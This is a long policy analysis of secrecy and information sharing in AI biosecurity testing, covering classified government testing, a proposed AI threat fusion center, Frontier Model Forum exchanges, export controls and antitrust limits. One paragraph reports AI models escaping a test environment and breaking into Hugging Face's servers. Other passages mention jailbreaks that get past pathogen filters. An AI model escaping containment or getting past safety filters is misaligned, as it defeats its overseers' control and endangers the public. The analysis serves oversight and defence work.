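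The threat of prison also deters deliberate leaks of classified material. An official or contractor who discloses it can face criminal charges, whereas a company usually dismisses or sues an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement. Criminal penalties do less to deter foreign hackers. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. A federal store of failed biological tests would be at least as attractive to hackers, so secure facilities are useful only if agencies also limit how much they collect.

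Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, defends secrecy on different grounds. It argues that private companies know more than the government about AI safety, and that early access is valuable mainly because it gives the government a head start, including in offensive and defensive cyber operations, which officials would naturally want to keep private. The offensive part of this argument does not apply to biology, because the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and later joined the treaty that bans them. It therefore has no legitimate offensive advantage to protect, and unexplained secrecy about what AI can do in this field could make other governments suspicious.

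### Who cannot take part

The expertise of its cleared staff limits how well the government can test AI models. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that staffing cuts early in Trump's second term depleted federal expertise in biological defence, and that the White House is now trying to strengthen its safeguards. The June order expanded recruitment of cybersecurity specialists but contained no similar measure for biologists. Guerra's move to RAND shows how easily the government can lose experienced staff, though outside researchers can still draw on her expertise.

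Turnover among senior officials matters more when so little is public. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who implemented the June order, lost his job in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Companies that have relied on informal understandings with one group of officials may find that those officials' successors interpret the same seven pages differently. Outsiders would have no text that would let them notice the change.

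US agencies normally grant security clearances only to citizens, which excludes many of the scientists at American AI companies and universities, as well as specialists in allied countries. The June directive went further and barred Anthropic's foreign employees from their own company's models, regardless of their role in safety work. Axios reports that it is unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. This is a serious omission because an outbreak would cross borders.

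Smaller American companies are also at a disadvantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the framework. They have less need to read it because it does not apply to open models. But a smaller company that expects to build a covered model next year would want to know what the reviewers will ask, and its larger rivals already have that information.

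Closed testing also prevents the public from noticing mistakes. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings, including those about biological weapons, to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Either could happen, but the public is unlikely to find out which while the centre publishes nothing.

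Protect Democracy contrasts this with the response to a cyberattack in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a technical report, and two independent research groups had published their own analysis of what the models did. Other developers could learn from both but could not find out whether the government tests for the same failure. After a biological incident, investigators would have to withhold the model's answers, but they could publish the cause of the failure.

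### Secret evidence and secret rules

In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. Stan reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right also wants the framework published.

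Defenders of the framework can reply that security law has long relied on secret evidence. The State Department can designate a foreign terrorist organisation partly on the basis of classified material, and judges can review that material without showing it to the organisation. A special court approves intelligence surveillance in closed hearings. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from much of the court review that applies to other regulations. On this view, AI testing needs no more openness than other national security work.

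The reply is convincing about evidence but much weaker about rules. The law on terrorist designations is public, so anyone can read the standard the State Department must meet, even if they cannot read the file. In 2013, leaks revealed that the surveillance court had secretly accepted a reading of the law broad enough to allow the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Congress responded in 2015 by requiring the government to review the court's most important opinions for release. Companies also have some rights. After President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned firm, to sell its American wind farms on security grounds, a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the firm should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to answer it. Anthropic, by contrast, received a letter without specifics and had ninety minutes to comply.

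The groups asking for publication mostly want the rules published. Protect Democracy says it wants only the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the criteria for access, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* similarly accepts that officials should hide details that would help an attacker, but says there is no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

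Some of the information they want is riskier to release than they acknowledge. Hackers could learn from a list of trusted partners which organisations have powerful models before the public does, and very precise criteria could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. Neither risk is a reason for the government to withhold the definition of a covered model, the review procedure or the legal basis for the arrangement. Testing for biological risks could follow the same division, with public rules on who conducts a test and what happens after a failure, but secret questions and answers. If the two sides dispute a particular passage, someone independent can read it before its release is decided. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the judge in Protect Democracy's case may examine the withheld pages in private before deciding whether the government must release them.

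## The proposal for a classified AI threat fusion center

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former Pentagon official, proposed a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center where AI companies and intelligence agencies would show each other evidence. The proposal came two weeks after the government lifted its suspension of Anthropic's models. "Fusion" is an intelligence term for combining reports from different sources into one assessment. Government and company staff with security clearances would work together at the center on the misuse of AI, starting with biology.

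Rebecca Hersman once ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction, and is now a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy organisation. The "Mythos moment" in her title refers to spring 2026, when Anthropic judged one of its models too good at hacking for general release. She expects a biological equivalent and thinks officials and companies will improvise again unless they build a channel first. Part of her evidence is a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though she concedes that it measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

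### What each side knows

Intelligence agencies may know which groups want biological weapons, who supplies them and where they have failed, but they do not routinely see what those groups ask a chatbot. An AI company can read its users' conversations and knows what its model can do. It usually cannot tell whether a user who asks worrying questions is a student, a novelist or someone an agency is already watching.

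Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that AI companies without access to classified intelligence have focused on one kind of attacker, a lone person making a pandemic virus, and pay much less attention to states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons and explosives. They also warn that someone who uses AI to get around export controls for a chemical attack may be rehearsing for a biological one, so a company that looks only for pandemic threats could miss the early signs. The argument is plausible, but outsiders can't easily test it because much of the evidence about what states and terrorist groups are doing is secret.

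Companies and agencies have more practice exchanging warnings about hacking, which happens every day. Biological attacks are rare, so there are few cases to learn from, and Hersman says there is no established channel for sharing information about them.

### How the center would work

The center's staff would exchange secret and commercially sensitive threat data with companies every day and write risk assessments that draw on both kinds. They would run classified tests of frontier models and check whether an adversary could manipulate a model or the classifier that protects it. In a crisis, they would pass on warnings. Companies could also ask them whether releasing a dataset would create an information hazard, which could be valuable because an agency may have evidence of what likely attackers already know.

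Companies would give the center patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts with the model's answers, findings about what their models can do, and signs of foreign targeting or misuse. They would withhold proprietary information and any logs that identify users. Hersman plans for secure storage but sets no limit on how long the center would keep this material. It would attract spies even without users' names.

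She expects clearances for company staff to remain slow and open only to US citizens. The center would therefore rely on a small core of cleared experts, some on loan from companies or other agencies. It would give anyone else who needed a particular secret a one-time briefing on that secret alone, known as a "read-on". Companies would help pay for staff, since government salaries are well below theirs.

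Everyone else would depend on tear lines. The author of an intelligence report puts the secret details, such as who the informant is or how an agency intercepted a message, above the line and restates the useful part below it for readers with a lower clearance or none. The list of nuclear warning signs that the National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic served a similar purpose. This approach won't work for all intelligence. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could reveal how an agency obtained it.

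Two legal protections would encourage companies to take part. Firewalls would stop officials from using shared threat data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. Safe harbors would reduce companies' legal liability, including under export law, for sharing information in good faith. The center would not collect foreign intelligence or conduct domestic policing.

Hersman models her proposal on the National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress wrote into law in 2004 after the September 11 attacks exposed how poorly American agencies shared information. She values its legal authority, its oversight, its rules for protecting information about Americans, and its ability to bring the National Security Agency's technical staff together with CIA analysts. But the agencies that give that center information all answer to the president, whereas an AI company could stop sending reports to the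 proposed center at any time.

Partly for that reason, Hersman suggests that companies and government share control of the center. Companies would be more likely to trust a body they helped run, but they would also have a say over the people testing their models. Her outline includes no independent scientist or other outsider to check either side.

### An invented report

Suppose a company called Larkfield notices that a customer has spent three weeks asking its chatbot how laboratory suppliers check new buyers, and how a business with no history might pass those checks. The model refuses to answer most of the questions. A Larkfield investigator reads the conversations, suspects a front company but has no proof, and closes the account.

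Larkfield's cleared liaison officer writes a report with the questions, the answers, the dates and the customer's cover story. She leaves out the customer's name and payment details and sends the report over the center's secure network. An analyst there finds an intelligence report about a foreign group that has approached suppliers with nearly the same story. Only a few people are allowed to read the intelligence report, because it could expose an informant.

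The analyst writes an assessment with a tear line. The text above the line describes the group, the informant's account and how confident the analyst is that the cases are connected. Below the line, the analyst writes only that people seeking restricted supplies may claim to run a certain kind of business and ask certain questions. This part does not mention Larkfield. The company's engineers use it to adjust their classifier, while other developers search their own records. One developer finds two similar accounts and reports them, so the analyst learns that the problem may extend beyond one customer.

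| Person | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's investigator | Full conversations and account details | Any intelligence about the group |
| Larkfield's liaison officer | Her own report and, after a read-on, why it matters | Secrets outside that briefing |
| Center's analyst | Larkfield's report and the intelligence report | The customer's name |
| Larkfield's engineers | Text below the tear line | The group, the informant and the strength of the match |
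| Other developers' staff without clearances | Text below the tear line | All of that, and which company made the report |

If the analyst thinks the group is close to acting, someone has to identify the customer. Hersman wants quick responses to serious misuse, but she also wants to keep logs that identify customers out of the center and to distance the center from police work. She does not describe how a case would pass from the center to the police. Larkfield could call the FBI itself, but its investigator doesn't know how serious the match is, and the liaison officer may not be free to tell him. The center would need a rule on when an analyst may ask for a name and who must approve the request.

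The customer may also be innocent, since someone opening a small laboratory could ask the same questions. Engineers who see only the text below the line can't judge how strong the match was, so they might block many legitimate customers, who couldn't find out why.

### The June 2026 memorandum

Hersman hoped to attach her center to work that President Trump had already ordered. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, mainly instructs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. One paragraph gave the Secretary of War (formerly Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships were meant to protect advanced American AI, including from distillation, in which a rival copies a model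 by training another on its answers. Partners could share threat intelligence, run joint red-team exercises, help vet personnel and improve the security of data centers.

The paragraph does not mention biology. Trump did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, or to the health department. It also canceled the October 2024 memorandum under which agencies were supposed to plan classified tests of chemical and biological risks. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may cover biology, but the public cannot read it.

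Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats the memorandum and the executive order of 2 June as a move towards caution. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) takes the opposite view and accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. That criticism is also relevant to the fusion center, because many of the prompts it received would come from Americans.

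Hersman acknowledges that the memorandum does not call for anything like her center. She considers the memorandum too focused on cyber threats and its partnerships too ad hoc, and she wanted officials to add a standing body for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. She published her proposal 40 days into the 120-day period, which ended on 3 October 2026. It is unclear what the agencies had set up by then or whether they had considered her idea. They had no duty to announce the partnerships, so the lack of an announcement would not mean that they had missed the deadline.

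### Cheaper and more open alternatives

Hersman presents her center as a more concrete version of ideas from three think tanks. The closest is in *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They would make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American intelligence agencies, a "federal fusion point" for information about AI risk. The office would collect secret intelligence, and CAISI would gather reports from companies and outside testers. Agencies and companies would then receive the combined findings at suitable classification levels.

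This would avoid creating a new institution, but companies would mostly receive finished reports and have no role in running the system. Rosen and Covino also want at least $84 million a year for CAISI, more than eight times its reported budget, and a reserve of cleared experts for emergencies. Hersman suggests staffing her center from such a reserve.

CSET would build on existing bodies. The Frontier Model Forum could act as a contact point between its member companies and security agencies, and CAISI and the national laboratories would continue tests that use classified data. CSET worries more about secrecy than Hersman does. It accepts that officials may want to keep new AI capabilities quiet for a while, but argues that publishing even some sensitive information lets civil society respond and reduces mistrust abroad.

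*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that CAISI lead on AI risk and that AI companies join an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which an industry exchanges security warnings. It also recommends that officials draft a plan for compulsory information sharing and dangerous-capability tests in case voluntary arrangements fail.

CNAS expects voluntary promises to become harder to keep as they become more expensive. It cites Google, which agreed in 2024 to report publicly on what its systems could do. After launching Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company took three weeks to publish a brief document and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation.

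An older proposal would admit more people. In November 2023 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security brought together 51 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. Company representatives said they were ready to cooperate but wanted the government to explain which biological risks mattered most and how to test for them. The Center's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) therefore recommended a regular public-private forum, which the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) would create with the Department of Energy.

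Designated company staff would apply for clearances, and the government might give them classified briefings. Academics and civil society groups would also take part, and outside biologists would advise both companies and officials. This would bring in expertise that a group of only cleared Americans might lack, but it would also make leaks more likely. The Johns Hopkins team suggested publishing some information about the tests and giving selected outside experts secure access to the rest so that they could criticise it.

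The team also warned that other countries could mistake American government tests involving dangerous biology for weapons work. Hersman's classified evaluations would carry the same risk, though an outside scientist who had seen them could offer some reassurance. Johns Hopkins would prioritize pandemic-scale harm, whereas Hersman and Nelson think that AI companies already focus too much on pandemics. A small staff with security clearances would have to settle that disagreement before choosing its first tests.

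### Whether companies would report

A company will not volunteer a weakness in its model if it thinks officials may respond by shutting the model down. The June suspension made that fear reasonable, and Hersman herself describes the government's handling of it as seemingly punitive and arbitrary. The administration also clashed with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* reports that the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the government had never applied that label to an American company before, and Anthropic sued.

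The June memorandum gave agencies another way to punish companies. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which bars suppliers from disabling AI systems that the military depends on. An agency can grant a waiver of up to a year for certain purposes, including sharing threat intelligence. Officials therefore foresaw that they might want threat information from a company they were trying to drop. Such a company would have little reason to volunteer more than its contract required.

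A firewall would reassure companies only if it also applied to agencies outside the center. The Commerce Department could learn of the same flaw from a customer or a rival, and the company that reported it could never be sure that its own report was not the source. Congress could write the protection into law, but it would also have to keep that law in force. Hersman's precedent for safe harbours is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies complains in *Red Kraken* that the act now depends on recurring short-term extensions.

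If the firewall had no exceptions, the center's staff might learn that a model on sale to the public gave real help towards a biological weapon, and that its developer was doing nothing about it, but be unable to tell an agency with the power to act. The center would then be protecting the company instead of the public. It would be easier to defend a narrower promise that companies won't be penalized for honest reports but will not be protected if they ignore a serious warning.

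The government could instead make reporting compulsory. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a developer explain before release why its system does not threaten national security. If something later weakened any claim in that explanation, the developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could investigate the cause.

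A legal duty of this kind would catch clear failures but might miss early suspicions. Larkfield's model refused most of the questions, so the company might reasonably decide that it had no incident to report. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, which is continuous, usually two-way and not tied to a particular event. It warns that confusing the two can produce badly designed rules. The forum represents companies that would have to obey such rules, so it has an interest in keeping them narrow, but the distinction is sound. Congress could require companies to report serious incidents and let them share early suspicions voluntarily through a center.

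### Clearances, foreign staff and allies

Hersman's design assumes a shortage of clearances and works around it with read-ons and tear lines. Both could cause delays. An official has to decide what can safely go below each tear line. The agency that supplied the secret would take the blame for a leak, but probably not for a chatbot that helped an attacker, so it has good reason to put very little below the line. Hersman also wants classification levels to fall automatically with time. That would help researchers studying past cases more than engineers, who may have replaced the model before the information reached them.

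Staff turnover would make the shortage worse. A company with three cleared employees could lose most of its access if two of them left for a rival. The June memorandum offers companies help with vetting and orders officials to start building a reserve of outside AI talent, but it does not provide for faster clearances or more biologists.

Foreign employees would have to work from the text below the tear line. Hersman thinks it is neither realistic nor appropriate to share sensitive information widely in companies that employ non-US citizens. A foreign head of biosecurity could therefore manage a classifier without knowing why it blocks a particular question. She also could not correct an intelligence analyst who mistook a routine laboratory purchase for a sign of danger. Companies might respond by reserving such jobs for US citizens, which would leave them with fewer experts to choose from.

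Allied governments would depend on what the US government chose to send them. Hersman thinks a jointly run center would take too long to negotiate. She prefers links with UK AISI and the international network of AI safety institutes, and later perhaps with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Hoover Institution (2024) published a more ambitious argument that AI threats should be assessed with allies because the industry depends on talent, technology and money from around the world.

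*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the British and American institutes share some kinds of information with the wider network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Case-by-case decisions may work well for testing methods, which stay useful for months, but a report of suspicious use can lose its value in days. If one of the two matching customers in the Larkfield case lived in Germany, which is outside the Five Eyes, the German police might hear about that customer only after an American official had written a tear line.

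## Sharing among AI companies, and the export and antitrust rules that limit it

AI companies can also warn one another directly, without waiting for an official to write a tear line. In March 2025, six of them agreed to do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in 2023. Their agreement is the main working example of trusted-party sharing between AI developers, and it requires no security clearance. But because the members are competitors and rely on foreign experts, antitrust and export law limit what they can tell each other.

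### What the six companies agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could exchange and what legal protections they needed. Participation is voluntary, and only members receive the information. The agreement covers three categories of information, which the table illustrates with invented biological examples.

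| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | A jailbreak that gets past a filter on questions about pathogens |
| Threats | Attempts to break into a model or manipulate it | Signs that a group is trying to steal an unreleased model |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | A test result showing that a model solves a problem that used to stop amateurs |

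The customer in the Larkfield example, who asked a chatbot how laboratory suppliers check new buyers, may not fit any of these, because he neither broke into the model nor exposed a flaw in it. Members might still read "threats" broadly enough to include him, since the Forum lists potential threat actors among its examples.

The narrow scope is deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, that it lets engineers working on a particular problem exchange what they need without sorting through everything else. Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. A member could use a jailbreak shared by a rival to write artificial training examples that fix the same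 weakness in its own model, but could not use the rival's test results to plan a better product. That limit would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns that a competitor's model has a new ability cannot forget it when she returns to her own work.

### What the Forum reports and what outsiders can check

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared the information covered by the agreement. Its *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful biological research. In May it said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

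Outsiders know only who the members are, what the agreement covers and how members may use the information. The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure that members comply with antitrust law, but it has not publicly described how those systems work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) assessed the agreement that November and found the details of its implementation and use unclear.

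The later update addressed part of that criticism by naming the kinds of material exchanged. It did not say how many reports were shared or identify any model that a member changed as a result. Its examples are all flaws or safeguards, so it is unclear whether any company has told its rivals that its own model gained a dangerous biological ability. The Forum has good reason to keep the reports secret, but it could publish how many it handled in each category and how long members took to fix the problems, which would help an attacker very little.

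People who work on AI security still seem to see information sharing as an unsolved problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research. The leaders ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among the field's priorities, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, but information sharing is not among the recommendations they disclosed as closely aligned with its business.

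### Reporting tiers for biological tests

Ten days before it announced the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a scheme for deciding who should see the results of a biological safety test. The scheme grew out of discussions with experts and reflects the members' early thinking.

| Tier | Who sees the information | What it includes |
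|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings and limitations; usually the models tested |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and an outline of how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | People who need it to deal with the risk, such as the developer or a security agency | Ways to exploit a specific model, training data and private question sets |

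The Forum assigns information to a tier by type and then adjusts the tier based on the results, whereas RAND scores each project. For example, a company that tests whether its model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures could publish the model's score, the score of human experts and one sample question with the name of the virus removed. Other developers might see the detailed method, while the full set of questions stayed with the company and its testers. If the test exposed a way to extract dangerous answers, the company would withhold that technique until engineers had fixed the flaw or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed.

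Under this scheme, the public gets the least detail about the worst results, and a company whose model crosses a danger threshold may publish little more than an overall risk level. Some experts told the Forum that companies should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. Withholding more about a dangerous model is sensible, but the company that picks the tier also has a commercial interest in keeping bad results quiet. The Forum does not explain who decides which recipients are trustworthy or who settles disputes over the right tier.

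The tiers also fit awkwardly with the agreement, because they keep specific weaknesses out of trusted networks, while members exchange jailbreaks under the agreement. The two are compatible if the same jailbreak works on several models, since each developer needs it to fix its own model. If a flaw affects only one model, the tiers would let its developer tell others that a model can be exploited without revealing which model or how.

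### How export law applies to a safety test

Two sets of US regulations can restrict who sees biological information. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains how both apply to AI tests. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, including information needed to produce certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, including biological agents designed or modified for military use.

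Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public, but a company's confidential test results generally do not qualify. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* adds that a model can combine public facts into guidance that nobody has published, and that answering one user is not the same as publishing. Keeping test results confidential brings them under export law, as with the 2012 bird flu papers. The Forum's members cannot avoid this by sharing only with one another, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and sending controlled test results to its staff there would be an ordinary export.

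Under the deemed-export rule, officials treat disclosing controlled information to a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export to that colleague's home country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, but it can apply to a scientist on a work visa.

Tests can easily produce controlled information by accident. The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of military technology. According to Just Security, every model produced information that would probably fall under ITAR in at least one category, in response to straightforward questions and without jailbreaks. This is good evidence that models can create a legal problem, but because the testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, it is weaker evidence that models can help someone make a weapon.

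### A licence that arrives after the release date

Suppose Larkfield has four weeks to test a new model before its release. On day 4, an American tester in its San Francisco office gets a detailed answer from the model about producing a toxin. The tester wants a colleague, a Brazilian virologist on a work visa, to check its accuracy. A company lawyer decides that the EAR controls the answer. Showing it to the virologist would therefore count as an export to Brazil, even if they work in the same office.

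The Commerce Department does not require a licence to share certain biological information with citizens of countries in the Australia Group, a 43-member arrangement against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Brazil is not a member. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first licence can take a month or more, so the table assumes 30 days.

| Step | If no licence is needed | If a licence takes 30 days |
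|---|---|---|
| Tester gets the answer; Larkfield applies if necessary | Day 4 | Day 4 |
| Virologist reviews it | Days 4–8 | Days 34–38 |
| Engineers repair the safeguard | Days 9–15 | Days 39–45 |
| Testers repeat the test | Days 16–20 | Days 46–50 |
| Release, planned for day 28 | Day 28 | Day 50, 22 days late |

A British virologist could probably have seen the answer on day 4, because the United Kingdom belongs to the Australia Group. But if the answer had described an agent modified for military use, ITAR would have applied, and Larkfield would have needed the State Department's permission to show the answer to either virologist. ITAR has some exemptions for Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but they exclude biological agents.

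Larkfield could have avoided much of the delay by planning ahead. Both departments can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated disclosures to named people. These work well for permanent staff, but not when a company discovers mid-test that it needs a specialist it has never worked with. The Brazilian virologist might also have questioned the model herself, and would then have read the answer before any lawyer could classify it.

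Just Security suggests that AI companies manage this risk with technology control plans, which universities, national laboratories and defence companies already use. Under such a plan, a company logs how employees use its internal models, screens staff, restricts access to sensitive systems, and trains and audits the people who use them. After a leak, the logs would also help the company find out who had seen a dangerous answer.

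### Three choices and several proposed reforms

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a company without a licence or an exemption must either delay the release, use only American testers, or share the information anyway and risk civil or criminal penalties. Delay gives competitors an advantage. Using only Americans keeps the test on schedule but may exclude the person best able to tell whether a convincing answer is correct. A company might also narrow its biological tests to avoid producing controlled information, but it would then know less about its own model.

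The Export Administration Regulations also forbid US citizens, wherever they work, to provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not apply to a safety tester who asks a model about weapons in order to block the answers, but they want the Commerce Department to confirm that.

It is hard to tell how often these rules have hindered a real test. Bloomfield and colleagues cite no company that abandoned a test because of export law and no tester whom the government punished. Their best evidence is an October 2025 letter from OpenAI to the White House that listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI knows its own operations, but it would also benefit from lighter regulation.

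The least drastic reform would be official guidance on which tests need a licence and which licence to use, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues also propose exemptions under both sets of rules for approved organisations that test AI models. Officials could limit the exemptions to experts from low-risk countries and require companies to screen staff, keep records and submit to audits. OpenAI asked for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences, which would be broader than these exemptions.

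Guidance would be the easiest to introduce because it would mostly explain powers that the departments already have. An exemption would save more time, but its value would depend on the audits, because without them a company with poor security could share weapons-related information as freely as a careful one.

Any exemption for testing should leave companies responsible for what they release to the public. Export law gives them a reason to test thoroughly, because a developer could be in breach if its model provides controlled information to foreign users. Just Security notes that civil liability does not depend on intent, so a company could not automatically excuse itself by saying a user had tricked the model.

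Companies also cannot assume that today's exemptions will last. When the Commerce Department suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, it cited a law on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation that lets it notify a company that particular exports need a licence, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Officials can therefore impose a new requirement by letter. Under a similar order, a company would lose the help of even its British and Canadian experts.

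### What rivals may tell each other

Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. Companies that exchange current prices or production plans can coordinate and stop competing, even without a signed agreement. AI developers that discuss dangerous models will learn something about one another's products, which could make their lawyers cautious about any sharing.

The most relevant official guidance is the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's April 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. The two agencies said they would normally judge such sharing under the "rule of reason", which means comparing competition with and without the agreement and asking whether the agreement would help companies raise prices or reduce output, quality or innovation. The agencies look at why companies share the information, what kind of information it is and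 whether sharing it is likely to harm competition.

US antitrust agencies concluded that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A threat signature, a pattern of data that identifies a piece of malicious software, helps other companies block an attack but contains no information about competitors' future prices. Information about a jailbreak is similar, since it is technical and useful for defence.

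Warnings about capabilities of concern are less clearly safe under antitrust law. If a company tells its rivals that a model due in March can perform a dangerous biological task, it also tells them what it plans to sell and when. The 2014 statement relied partly on a 2000 letter in which the Justice Department approved security exchanges organised by the Electric Power Research Institute. The Institute's plan excluded discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. An AI company could reduce the risk by omitting the model's name and release date, and sharing only the kind of ability it found and how it tested for it.

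Joint decisions to delay models carry more antitrust risk than shared warnings. If all six members promised to hold back their models until they had fixed a common flaw, they would be agreeing to restrict output. They might argue that public safety required it, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding because, they said, price competition would make buildings dangerous. The members would be legally safer if each received the same warning and decided for itself whether to delay. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* aims to develop common approaches to risk thresholds in biology. A voluntary standard for measuring danger is probably easier to defend than a binding promise about which models to sell.

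The 2014 statement also offers companies no safe harbour or protection from liability, according to Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014). Customers or rivals can still sue under antitrust law and, if they win, recover three times their losses. Congress passed an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat indicators in 2015, but most results of biological tests would probably fall outside it.

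Official policy has also become less encouraging. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the 2014 statement relied on. Mondaq's *DOJ Speaks Again Information Exchanges Can Constitute Standalone Violation of Antitrust Laws* describes the Justice Department's later position that sharing competitively sensitive information can break the law even without an agreement to fix prices. The department would still apply the rule of reason, so a well-designed safety exchange should have a strong defence. Organisations can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned exchange, as the Federal Trade Commission explained in 2014. An answer specifically about biological capabilities would give the Forum's members more certainty than guidance on computer viruses.

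### Fast warnings for members only

The Forum's member companies can act on a warning faster than almost anyone else because they have the models, employ people who understand them and can change a safeguard without asking permission. Before the agreement, the Forum had briefed their researchers on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's misuse reports. A fusion center could add secret intelligence, but its staff would first have to decide who could read it.

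Sharing among AI companies is weak mainly because each company judges its own risks. A company has good reason to report a jailbreak that works on everyone's models, because it may want similar help later, but it has less reason to admit that its own model has a dangerous ability that no competitor has found. Such a report could embarrass the company and reveal its technical progress, and outsiders could not tell if it kept quiet. For this reason, some companies let outside reviewers read their full safety reports.

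The exchange does not give governments a dependable source of warnings either. The Frontier Model Forum's slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), state that the Forum plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. The Forum argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. That is probably true of early suspicions, but keeping sharing separate from mandatory reporting leaves the same gap as the fusion center's proposed firewall, because members could learn of a serious danger in a rival's model and leave its developer to decide whether to tell officials. The Forum is exploring ways to share information with governments but does not say how it would handle such a case.

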